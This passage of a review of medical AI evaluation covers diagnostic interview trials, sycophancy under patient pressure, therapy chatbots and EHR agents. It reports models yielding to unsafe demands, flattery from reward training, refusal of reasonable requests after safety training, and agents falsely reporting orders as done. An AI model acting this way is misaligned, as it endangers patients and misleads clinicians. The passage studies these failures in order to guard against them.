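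*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison fairer by using video. In this version of AMIE, one component talks to the patient, another watches and listens for physical signs, and a third keeps a running list of goals, such as finding out exactly when a chest pain began and whether it spreads. AMIE and a group of ten physicians each covered 100 scenarios with 15 actors. Twenty other physicians graded the recordings, partly with a 20-point checklist written for each scenario.

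| Measure | AMIE | Physicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| History-taking (checklist) | 86% | 78% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 91% | 77% |
| Correct diagnosis in the first three | 98% | 90% |
| Treatment planning (checklist) | 79% | 67% |
| Guiding the patient through a physical examination | 72% | 39% |
| Average length | 8.9 minutes | 9.3 minutes |

The difference for the first three diagnoses could be due to chance, but the other differences are unlikely to be. AMIE took a fuller history in about the same time. Still, an average checklist score doesn't show whether the missing 14% included danger signs, and the graders noted cases in which AMIE failed to give advice about danger signs. In one examination the actor moved the wrong knee and AMIE didn't notice. In separate automated tests, AMIE scored only 24% for recognising tremors. The physicians also had to keep their cameras off,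 which may have made it harder for them to build rapport.

The best evidence from real patients comes from *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026). Between April and November 2025, 100 adults at a Boston clinic had a text conversation with AMIE, Google's diagnostic AI, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. A physician watched every conversation live, with instructions to stop it if there was a risk of harm or severe distress, or if the patient asked. Google has also tested a version of AMIE whose advice a physician must approve first.

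The supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations. This is reassuring, but the true rate of conversations that need to be stopped could still be as high as about 3%. The supervisors also added or corrected something three times, which nobody would have done if the system had been unsupervised. Once they asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have, and once they clarified when the patient should seek emergency care.

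Eight weeks later, reviewers used the medical records to establish each patient's final diagnosis. AMIE had listed the right diagnosis for 90% of the 98 patients who also attended their appointments. The right diagnosis was among its first three for 75% and ranked first for 56%. Graders who didn't know the source found no significant difference between AMIE and the doctors in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their plans, though the doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective. The doctors had important advantages, since they could examine the patient and read the medical record, and most had also seen AMIE's transcript.

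The study also shows why a system shouldn't use its own confidence to decide when to stop asking questions. AMIE became more confident as conversations went on, whether or not its final list was right. Conversations that ended with the right diagnosis tended to be on track from the first exchange and then improved, while the others did not improve with more questions. In the chest-pain example, each further question about the sore spot likewise made the system more confident without giving it any information about the stairs.

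### Trials of interviews before an appointment

Larger trials have tested systems that interview patients before a doctor sees them. Tao and colleagues tested one such system, PreA, in a randomised trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. PreA asked patients questions by text or voice for about three and a half minutes, then gave the specialist a report with the history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. One group used PreA alone, another used it with help from staff, and a third went straight to the specialist.

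Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who hadn't used it. Including the time specialists spent reading the reports, PreA saved about 1.1 minutes, or 24%. Patients who had used it also found communication with the doctor easier, rating it 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 among those who hadn't. Results were similar with and without help from staff.

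These results measure efficiency and experience, and they provide little evidence about whether PreA found the right facts. Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, points out that the trial didn't check diagnoses against a reliable standard or count harm to patients. The specialists rated PreA's reports far more useful than the comparison reports, which contained only the patient's age and sex. Patients also did more of the work, spending about 6.7 minutes on the interview and consultation combined instead of 4.4.

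Comparing PreA's diagnoses with the specialists' notes doesn't establish its accuracy either. The two agreed in about two thirds of cases. In most of the others, the specialist had written nothing to compare, and outright disagreement was rare. Even full agreement could mean that PreA and the specialist missed the same symptom, or that the specialist relied on the history PreA took.

A system that advises patients as well as questioning them can change their treatment. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, randomly offered a chatbot to outpatients at a large Chinese hospital in a trial covering more than 10,000 visits. The chatbot nearly always attached warnings when it discussed antibiotics or traditional Chinese medicine, but it recommended diagnostic tests freely. Only 17% of patients offered the chatbot used it. Even so, the share of visits with a prescription fell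 by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share with a test rose by 2.7 points from 23%. Patients with access also reported lower satisfaction and less intention to follow the doctor's advice, though these survey results are less precise. Fewer prescriptions may be good where doctors overprescribe, but the trial can't show how many patients went without a prescription they needed. Evaluators should therefore track what happens at the appointment, even if the system only prepares the patient for it.

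Another problem is that many people don't finish the conversation. In Google's trial of visit preparation, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, 802 adults held 866 health conversations, and only 57.7% reached the end. Completion rates were about the same for the structured agent and the simple chatbot. Clinicians graded only a sample of the completed conversations, so their favourable ratings don't cover the people who left early. Clinicians' and patients' ratings of the same conversations were also not significantly correlated.

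### Do results from simulations transfer?

There is a good case that these systems already match or beat physicians at taking a history. AMIE asked about more of the relevant facts than the physicians did, without taking longer. Ordinary care also sets a lower standard than people might expect. Brodeur and colleagues cite evidence that physicians often miss key parts of the history and interrupt patients within seconds. In Boston, physicians rated AMIE's conversations with real patients at least as highly as graders had rated an older version's conversations with actors, so that part of the simulated result did transfer. Current systems may do better still, since PreA used GPT-4o mini and AMIE in Boston used Gemini 2.5, both of which are now out of date.

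Sceptics can reply that the real patients were unusually easy to interview. The Boston clinic's staff had screened out emergencies, and the study took only English-speaking patients who had a computer and came with a single complaint. It excluded pregnancy and mental health problems, but in two of the 114 conversations patients started, one of these turned out to be the patient's real concern. Patients rated AMIE lower than actors had in earlier studies, and fewer than half considered it honest and trustworthy. Actors are also a poor substitute for the patients who need the most care. Nagda and colleagues acknowledge that their actors under-represented older people with several illnesses.

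Sorin and Klang reasonably point out that such limits on the studies aren't evidence that the systems lack the untested abilities. The evidence seems good enough to say that the best systems can take a thorough history from a cooperative adult with one non-urgent problem. It does not yet show that they reliably find emergencies among unselected patients, which a clinic needs to know before letting a system decide who can wait.

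A trial could test this directly. Sorin and Klang propose asking patients separately, before the interview, what they hope to discuss, and then checking whether the system asked about it and put it in the summary. To find danger signs that patients don't mention, a clinician would also have to interview each patient. If 2% of patients had a danger sign, a trial of 3,000 would include about 60 such patients. Even if the system missed none of these, its true miss rate could be as high as 5%.

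### What to require before patients use it

For each common complaint, clinicians should list the danger signs that the system must ask about before it reassures a patient. Separate software can then block the reassurance until every item has a clear answer. *A multi-agent large language model (LLM) platform for structured medical anamnesis* (Zaitseva, Ochotnicky and colleagues, 2026) describes an interviewer built around standard checklists such as SOCRATES, which covers the site, onset and character of a symptom and what makes it worse. The interviewer's histories fully matched the reference on every checklist in 87 of 100 simulated cases.

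A checklist about one pain can still miss another. The man with chest pain could answer every SOCRATES question about his sore spot without mentioning the stairs. The chest pain checklist therefore needs a separate question about exertion, and the system should also ask what else is bothering him. The wording of that last question matters. Sorin and Klang cite a study of 224 patients in which doctors left fewer concerns unaddressed when they asked about "something else", and visits didn't get longer.

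For each danger sign hidden in a test case, evaluators should record whether the system asked about it, whether it understood the answer, and whether the summary included it. A developer who knows only that the summary left out a danger sign can't tell which step to fix.

Evaluators should repeat the same cases in every language the clinic's patients speak, and with patients who write in fragments, misunderstand medical words or would rather speak than write. The number of missed danger signs should be about the same in each version. Tao and colleagues had 120 patients and carers from urban and rural areas try to make PreA fail during development. Its time savings held across levels of education and income, but an interview can be short because it is incomplete, so similar savings don't show that PreA was equally accurate for every group.

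Adapting a system by training it on local consultations isn't easy, because it can learn the doctors' shortcuts along with their language. This happened when Tao and colleagues trained a version of PreA on 515 recorded consultations. In tests with virtual patients, that version failed to give a diagnosis in 30% of cases and to suggest needed tests in 39%.

The system should tell patients at the start that it is an AI, and say who will read their answers and when. Disclosure may make those answers less informative. Nagda and colleagues cite research in which people described their symptoms less well when they believed they were writing to a chatbot rather than a doctor. But concealment would be deceptive, and patients who found out could reasonably stop trusting the clinic. It is better to test the system with people who know it is an AI, and to have it ask directly for details they might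 leave out.

Finally, the clinic has to define when the system stops asking questions and hands the patient over to staff. It should do this immediately if it finds a danger sign or the patient asks for a person. It should also do this if the problem is outside its scope, or if an important answer is still unclear after it has rephrased the question. The clinic also needs a rule for patients who stop responding, because so many people leave early. If the man says yes to the question about stairs and then closes the app, the clinic should already have his answer and someone should call him.

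## Keeping advice sound when patients push back or return for months

Suppose the man with chest pain says yes to the question about stairs, and the system advises him to see a doctor that day. He replies that he is only unfit, that his brother had the same tightness and it went away, and that he can't miss work before Friday. None of this is evidence about his heart, but the system may now abandon its good advice and tell him it is fine to wait until Friday.

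*MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) used 600 scripted conversations to measure how often models support a patient's unsafe belief under pressure. In each conversation, the patient states the belief, defends it with personal experience, friends' examples and online material, and finally demands agreement. Across 20 models, the share of replies that supported the belief rose from 5.9% after the first message to 75.7% after the fifth, so a test that ended after one answer would have rated these models as mostly safe. The models did worst when patients resisted advice to seek care. GPT-5.4 Mini had the lowest overall rate, but it still supported the belief at least once in half of its conversations. These rates may be too high for the best current products, because most of the models were small or open-weight and the scripted patient kept arguing however good the reply was.

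### How training on approval produces agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on people's ratings makes a model more likely to agree with a false belief. In the standard method, training multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor that grows with its predicted rating, or reward, $r$. The factor is roughly $e^{\beta r}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the training. If a share $p$ of the model's replies agreed with the false belief before training, the share afterwards, $p'$, satisfies

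$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r} \mid \text{reply agrees}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r} \mid \text{reply does not agree}]}$$

Suppose the last fraction is 2.7, because agreeable replies score somewhat better. A model that agreed 20% of the time before training will then agree about 40% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time will still agree less than 3% of the time. Training on approval therefore does the most damage on questions where the model's answers already varied. It can also do damage when agreeable replies score no better on average, if a few of them score extremely well and the training is strong.

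It is less clear how much raters favour agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded over 40,000 examples from three sets of human ratings. Raters chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points in the three sets. The margin was often largest where the user was right. For mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, it was 23.4 points in one set and slightly negative in another. So raters don't simply reward flattery. But training can amplify a small preference, so developers should specifically check the ratings for cases where the patient is wrong.

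In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, reinforced their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, which probably weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because its standard tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it, then began withdrawing it three days later.

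Shapira and colleagues propose slightly reducing the reward for agreeable replies, by just enough to stop training from making agreement with false beliefs more common. This wouldn't remove any sycophancy the model had before that training, so the developer would still have to test the finished system.

### Resisting illogical and unneeded requests

Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen, so it is false to say that one is safer than the other. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) sent five models 50 requests that treated two names for the same drug as different drugs. In earlier tests, the models had matched the names almost perfectly, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with every request, and Llama 3 8B with 94%. Llama 3 70B did best, but it refused only 42%.

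The models refused far more often when the researchers told them that they could refuse and should first recall how the two names were related. With these instructions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 94% of the requests and explained why, while GPT-4o mini refused 62%. But a developer can't write a reminder for every fact that a patient might get wrong. The researchers also trained two models on 300 examples of good refusals. After training, GPT-4o mini's refusal rate on cancer drugs that were not among the examples rose from 12% to 100%.

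After this training, GPT-4o mini carried out only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and Llama 3 8B only 12. Chen and colleagues consider this an acceptable balance, because the models explained their refusals and their scores on general tests barely changed. Twenty requests is a small sample, but a patient-facing service that refused a quarter of reasonable requests would be hard to defend.

Those requests came in a single message, but in *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated emergency patient pressed the model for ten rounds to provide something that guidelines advise against: opioids for a recent back strain, antibiotics for probably viral sinusitis, or a CT scan for a migraine. The researchers ran 1,425 encounters with 19 models in October 2025. Two physicians reviewed 95 of the conversations and almost always agreed with the automated graders about whether the model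 had given in. The table shows how often models gave in, for seven of them and overall.

| Model | Opioids | Antibiotics | CT scan | All requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 52% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12% | 44% | 52% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 60% | 68% | 47% |
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 32% | 52% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
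| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All 19 models | 27% | 38% | 44% | 36% |

A hospital needs separate results for each type of request. GPT-5, for example, looks fairly safe on average but agreed to half of the unnecessary scans. Peng and colleagues suggest that models resist requests for opioids better because the harm is immediate and widely discussed, whereas an unneeded scan does harm through radiation and chance findings that lead to more tests. The patient's tactic made little difference. Fear, anecdotes, persistence, confident assertion and citing studies each succeeded in 35% to 39% of encounters, so training a model against one tactic would probably achieve little.

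Every model had the relevant guideline in its instructions, but this evidently didn't protect most of them from pressure. Firmer instructions might have worked better, since these only told the model to "consider" guidelines and added that patient satisfaction was important. In Joy and Farhan's test, explicitly telling models to resist pressure lowered unsafe agreement from 58% to 44%. Instructions are worth using, but a developer shouldn't rely on them alone. A doctor would still have to order the scan if the system only answered closed-ended questions, but a system that could place orders might order the scan itself after giving in.

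Newer models give in to patient pressure less often, but they still do it. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), simulated patients insisted on a wrong diagnosis without adding any medical information. When the wrong diagnosis was a plausible alternative, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%, compared with an average of 32.1% across nine models. Some models also accepted invented diseases. Gemma 3 27B did so half the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

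GPT-5.6 Luna also changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of those conversations, usually to a disease that the patient hadn't mentioned. A patient's doubt alone could cause such a change, so an evaluator who counts only how often the model agrees with the patient will miss much of the instability. Some changes may have been improvements, because the first diagnosis was often wrong in the harder cases. It would be best to report changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right separately, as for clinicians who read a model's advice.

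The paper begins with the real case of Joe Riley, who had leukaemia and in 2025 refused his oncologist's treatment after a chatbot wrongly convinced him that he had a rare complication. His son got opinions from two doctors whose study the chatbot had misrepresented, but Riley still refused, and by the time he agreed to treatment it was too late to save him.

### Respecting a choice without giving in

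A system could pass all these tests by never changing its answer, but patients are sometimes right, and many decisions are theirs to make. Suppose the woman on amlodipine asks again about taking 20 mg a day. The system tells her that 10 mg is the maximum and that her doctor can add or change a drug. She replies that her sister takes 20 mg and feels fine. The system can acknowledge that a week of high readings is worrying, but it has no reason to change its answer because of her sister's dose.

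She then mentions that she has been taking two tablets a day since Monday and feels light-headed when she stands up. This is new evidence, so the advice has to change. She should take no more extra tablets and call a doctor or poison line now, and she needs an ambulance if she faints or has trouble breathing. A system trained only to resist pushback might repeat the dose limit and miss the emergency.

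Two weeks later her doctor suggests a second drug. She tells the system that she already takes four tablets a day and won't take a fifth. She is entitled to refuse, but the system should first explain what untreated high blood pressure can do over the years, ask what bothers her about another tablet, and mention that some tablets combine two drugs. If she still refuses, it should stop arguing and help her tell her doctor. Telling her that her readings are probably nothing to worry about would be giving in.

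New evidence can change the advice, and a patient's priorities can change the plan, but neither should change just because she repeats herself. An evaluator can test this by writing several versions of one conversation in which the patient only insists, supplies a relevant fact, or makes an informed refusal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader similarly begins by judging whether the user's claim deserves agreement, and it also identifies replies that wrongly challenge a valid claim.

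### When the conversation is the treatment

In talking therapy, an overly agreeable reply can be bad treatment. A person with an eating disorder who says that skipping lunch felt good needs a warm reply that doesn't approve of skipping meals. The best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth trained on dialogues they wrote based on established forms of psychotherapy. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* describes how the researchers randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot for four weeks (106 people) or join a waiting list (104 people). Therabot users could continue for another four weeks without reminders.

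Depression scores on the PHQ-9 questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 27, fell by 6.1 points after four weeks among people using Therabot and by 2.6 points among people on the waiting list. After eight weeks they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. The benefits for anxiety and weight concerns were also fairly large by the usual statistical standards.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that users' depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% from their own earlier scores. Over eight weeks, however, people on the waiting list improved about half as much as users did. The 3.7-point difference between the groups is still worthwhile for many patients, but participants knew which group they were in, and people on a waiting list have little reason to expect to feel better. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* recommends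 larger trials that compare such chatbots with another active treatment. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, made such a comparison in a pilot that randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires alone.

The Therabot result also depended on staff, who read all of the chatbot's messages after it had sent them. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff made about one correction for every 2,100 messages. That rate is low, but a service with a million similar users would need roughly 260,000 interventions of both kinds over the same period. Corrections also arrive after the patient has read the message. Michael Heinz, the study's first author, said that "no generative AI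 agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health. The trial is good evidence for a purpose-built chatbot monitored by staff, and much weaker evidence for the chatbots most people use, which have no such monitoring.

*Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of general-purpose models. Only seven were prospective, meaning researchers collected data as people used the models. Most of the others used written cases or old records. GPT-4 identified an estimated 83% of people with depression, anxiety, trauma or suicide risk, but the confidence interval ran from 38% to 97%. The review concluded that the evidence doesn't support routine unsupervised use for diagnosis, risk assessment, crisis response or therapy. It left out purpose-built systems such as Therabot, so the two findings are compatible.

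### Recognising a crisis early and late in a conversation

A therapy chatbot will sooner or later hear from someone who is thinking about suicide. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) sent five models 2,046 messages covering six kinds of crisis, including suicidal thoughts, self-harm, violent thoughts and drug withdrawal. Another model graded the replies using a marking scheme that psychologists and people with experience of mental illness helped write. GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek-V3.2 seldom gave harmful replies, while GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast gave them much more often. Self-harm and suicidal thoughts were among the categories with the most bad replies.

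All five models did worse when the person only hinted at the danger. They also tended to use stock phrases that didn't fit what the person had written. The test presented each message without any earlier conversation, which makes it easier to run but leaves out the hardest part, interpreting a message in light of earlier ones. For example, a question about how many tablets are in a packet is routine unless the person wrote an hour earlier that life wasn't worth living.

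OpenAI has published the most on this problem. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That would be about 1.35 million people a week if ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, the figure used in *AI in Psychotherapy* (Neacșu, 2026).

In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its own rules. Two months later, OpenAI reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. On a separate test of conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of replies that met its standards rose from 77% to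 91% with the new version of GPT-5.

The improvement is probably real, but OpenAI wrote both the standards and the tests. The clinicians it consulted agreed only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable, so even a perfect score wouldn't mean that every clinician approved. OpenAI chose difficult cases for these tests, so the scores don't estimate how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

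Risk can also build up over several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. Together with further training, they improved safe responses by 39% in tests where signs of suicide or self-harm were spread over several conversations. Without the underlying rates, we cannot tell how many failures remain. Graders gave the notes 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some evidently contained errors. A wrong note could lead ChatGPT to treat a patient as suicidal because of a remark about a film.

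### Memory, dependence and revenue

Memory makes a therapy chatbot more useful because patients don't have to explain a bereavement again every week, but it can also make the chatbot more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality also raised it, even when that person was not the user, while long analytical text slightly lowered it. The content of a long history seems to affect sycophancy more than its length does, and months of therapy consist almost entirely of personal material.

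People may also come to depend on the chatbot. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author of the Therabot trial, hadn't expected participants to treat the software almost like a friend. They often started conversations themselves, and use rose at difficult times such as the middle of the night. Dartmouth presents this as a sign of the trust that therapy needs, which is reasonable for a four-week treatment with staff in the background. Neacșu argues that constant availability and easy validation can lead people to rely on the chatbot to manage their feelings and make real relationships seem harder by comparison. That review was not systematic, and its explanation is plausible rather than proven. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the same share as for suicidal planning, though the two groups may overlap.

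A company that earns money from subscriptions or advertising has a reason to keep these users coming back. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks. But The Decoder reports that a leaked strategy paper from January of that year described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. The leak is a reason for hospitals not to rely on a developer's stated intentions, though it doesn't show that OpenAI trained its models to isolate people, and OpenAI has since trained them to encourage contact with others.

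Heavy use of a chatbot isn't always a bad sign, because therapy fails if people give up after two sessions. It is more useful to ask whether patients need the chatbot less as they recover, and whether they see other people more or less often while using it.

### What to require

Developers should test a system over many turns and several sessions. For example, they can send the same crisis message at the third, fiftieth and two-hundredth turn of a long conversation and at the start of a new session, then compare the replies. Evaluators should run these tests with memory switched on and off. They should also test for sycophancy in the same long conversations, including some where the patient is right.

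A system that patients use for months needs a very low error rate. If one reply in 1,000 is inappropriate and the errors are independent, about 23% of people who exchange 260 messages will receive at least one inappropriate reply. Real errors probably cluster among the patients with the most complicated problems, so fewer people would be affected, but some would receive several such replies.

Satisfaction is a poor measure of success, as OpenAI's 2025 update showed. Trials should measure symptoms, daily functioning, contact with other people and use of other care, and should follow patients for months after the novelty has worn off. They should record harms in a standard way. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* found that no study had reported a serious harm caused by a chatbot, but many hadn't reported on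 harms.

Crisis escalation has to work as well in the third month as on the first day. It shouldn't depend on the chat model alone, because the long conversation that weakens the model's replies could also weaken its judgment of risk. A separate program should check each new message along with any earlier warning signs, and should be able to alert staff even if the chat continues normally.

How practical this is depends on who uses the service. Suppose the program detects 90% of people at risk and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 0.15% of users are at risk, as OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT, only about 12% of the people it flags will be at risk. If 5% are, as might be true of a therapy service, about 83% will be. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a small pilot in which 8% of participants triggered an alert. Staff reviewed every alert within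 two hours and found none that required contacting the participant. A clinic could manage that workload, but a company with hundreds of millions of users would probably have to send most of those flagged to crisis lines and reserve its own staff for the clearest cases.

Whatever the law on AI therapy requires, a clinic that buys a therapy chatbot should also use the contract to limit commercial influence. The contract should bar the developer from using session length, return visits or subscription renewals as training rewards, from showing advertising in the conversations, and from using their content to target advertising. A fixed fee per patient would be better than payment by the minute or message, because the developer would earn nothing extra from a patient who can't stop talking to the chatbot.

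### People who have no other care

These restrictions could leave some people without any help. Jacobson estimates that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Nearly three quarters of the people who used Therabot were receiving no other treatment. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues note that almost half of the world's population lives in countries with fewer than one psychiatrist per 100,000 people. If a chatbot answers every mention of suicide with a phone number and ends the conversation, someone who writes at 3 a.m. may conclude that nobody wants to hear about it.

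This is a strong argument against refusing to talk, but a much weaker one against refusing particular requests. A chatbot can decline to say how many tablets would be fatal and still ask whether the person is safe now, whether the tablets are within reach and who could come over. It can also keep talking while the person calls a crisis line. Evaluators should count an abrupt refusal as a failure, just as they would a harmful answer.

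The lack of other care also makes mistakes more dangerous, because a patient with no therapist or doctor has nobody to notice that the chatbot has agreed for a month that her family would be better off without her. For such patients, the fair comparison is with having no help, and the Therabot trial suggests that a supervised chatbot can do better than that. The best use of scarce clinicians may therefore be to monitor many patients' conversations with a tested system and step in when needed. Where that isn't available, a general-purpose chatbot may still be better than nothing for someone who is lonely or mildly anxious, but there is little evidence that it is safe for someone in crisis.

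## Limiting what an agent can do in records, orders and prescriptions

Unlike a therapy chatbot, an agent connected to the health record can order a drug that a nurse gives an hour later. A hospital that uses such an agent has to decide which actions to allow, and needs software that blocks the others.

### Replacing low potassium

Many record systems exchange data in a standard format called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). An agent reads the record by sending search requests and changes it by sending requests that create entries, such as drug orders or referrals. Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026) point out in *PhysicianBench* that the agent has to ask for the record piece by piece and build up a picture from the replies, much as a doctor does when clicking through a chart. After each reply, the agent compares the result with its plan and chooses the next request.

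Chen, Postelnik and colleagues describe a typical task in *MedAgentBench v2*. The agent has to check a patient's latest potassium level and, if it is low, order potassium and a blood test for 8 a.m. the next day. Too little or too much potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm. The dosing rule is 10 mEq (milliequivalents, the usual unit for potassium) for every 0.1 mEq per litre below 3.5, so a result of 3.2 would call for 30 mEq.

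1. The agent looks up the patient. If two people on the ward share a surname and it picks the wrong one, it may carry out every later step perfectly for the wrong person.
2. It requests the potassium results and takes the most recent. That result may be stale, for example if the patient has had a dose of potassium since the blood test. The list may also be incomplete. Chen and colleagues limited each search to 200 entries to save computing costs, and they acknowledge that some of the agent's failures may have come from data it never received.
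3. It calculates the dose. The level is 0.3 below 3.5, so the patient needs 30 mEq. That amount of potassium chloride weighs about 2,250 mg, so an agent that confuses the two units could order a useless dose or a lethal one.
4. It checks for existing orders and creates a new one. If it overlooks an order that a doctor placed ten minutes ago, the patient may get a double dose. The same can happen if the first request succeeds, the confirmation gets lost and the agent tries again.
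5. It orders the morning blood test.
6. It reads both orders back from the record and reports that it has finished. If it doesn't read them back, it may report an order that doesn't exist.

In some attempts, Chen and colleagues' agent also made a mistake in logic, ordering potassium whatever the result was or ordering the follow-up test for patients whose level was normal. It had read the request for a follow-up test as a separate instruction, and they concede that a person might too. Their printed example also pairs an instruction about one patient number with a plan about another, probably because they combined two runs when preparing the paper. In a hospital, though, software should reject any order whose patient number differs from the one in the task.

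A false report that a task is complete is particularly dangerous because it looks like success. Liu and colleagues found that agents often wrote the correct action in their notes but never created the order. This was the main way the two models they examined most closely failed to carry out actions. If the missing order was for potassium, a doctor who read the note the next morning would assume the patient had received it.

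### How errors add up, and what checking changes

If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes the whole task correctly with probability

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

To reach 95% for the whole task without any checking, it would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time. That is a demanding standard, so it is usually easier to add checks. Let $p$ be the chance that a step is right and $c$ the share of errors that a check catches. If the agent can retry a step once after the check rejects it, the chance of getting the step right rises to

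$$p' = p + (1-p)\,c\,p$$

With $p = 0.98$ and $c = 0.9$, this is about 99.8%. The table shows what happens over 20 steps if the agent hands the task to a person whenever it can't continue.

| Design | Finishes correctly | Finishes with an unnoticed error | Hands over to a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No checks | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Checks every step and hands over at the first error it catches | 67% | 3% | 30% |
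| Checks every step, retries once, then hands over | 95% | 4% | Under 1% |

Checking without retrying doesn't complete any more tasks, but it prevents most of the hidden errors. Retrying completes far more tasks but lets slightly more errors through than handing the task over immediately, so a hospital might allow retries when an agent is reading data but not when it is ordering a dangerous drug.

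These figures depend on the check working differently from the agent. A model that rereads its own work will probably accept many of its own mistakes, and if the check catches only half of the errors, the 95% falls to 81%. A check that wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps will also interrupt about 18% of faultless tasks. Timing matters too, since a check that finds a double dose after the nurse has given it can only limit the damage.

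### Scores on simulated records

MedAgentBench tests agents on 300 tasks of ten types, using de-identified data from 100 Stanford patients. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, two internal medicine physicians wrote the tasks, and the agent has at most eight rounds to finish each one. The best model in the original study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 69.7% of the tasks.

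Chen and colleagues raised this to 91% with GPT-4.1, mainly by redesigning the software around the model. The original agent wrote raw web requests and often got the format wrong. The new one filled in structured forms, used a calculator for arithmetic and wrote out a plan before acting. Changing the model may account for some of the gain, but better tools would plausibly help any model.

Adding a memory raised the score to 98%. After some of the failures, the software wrote a note based on the task instruction, the wrong output and the right answer, and added it to the agent's instructions. Chen and colleagues tested the agent on tasks that hadn't produced a note, but those tasks were variations of the same ten types, so the 98% mainly measures how well the agent learned familiar tasks. One note added a rule to order a new blood sugar test if the record contained no earlier one, which the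 original instruction had left unclear. In a hospital, a note like this would change the treatment of every later patient, so a clinician should approve it as they would a new protocol.

PhysicianBench is much harder. Liu and colleagues built its 100 tasks from real cases in which primary care doctors had asked specialists for advice, and physicians reviewed each one. The agent has to search the record, decide on care, create the orders and write a note, which takes an average of 27 tool calls. The table shows results from May 2026 for six of the twelve models.

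| Model | Completed in a single attempt | Completed at least once in three attempts | Completed in all three attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 57% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 42% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29% | 38% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 38% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 19% | 28% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 9% | 3% |

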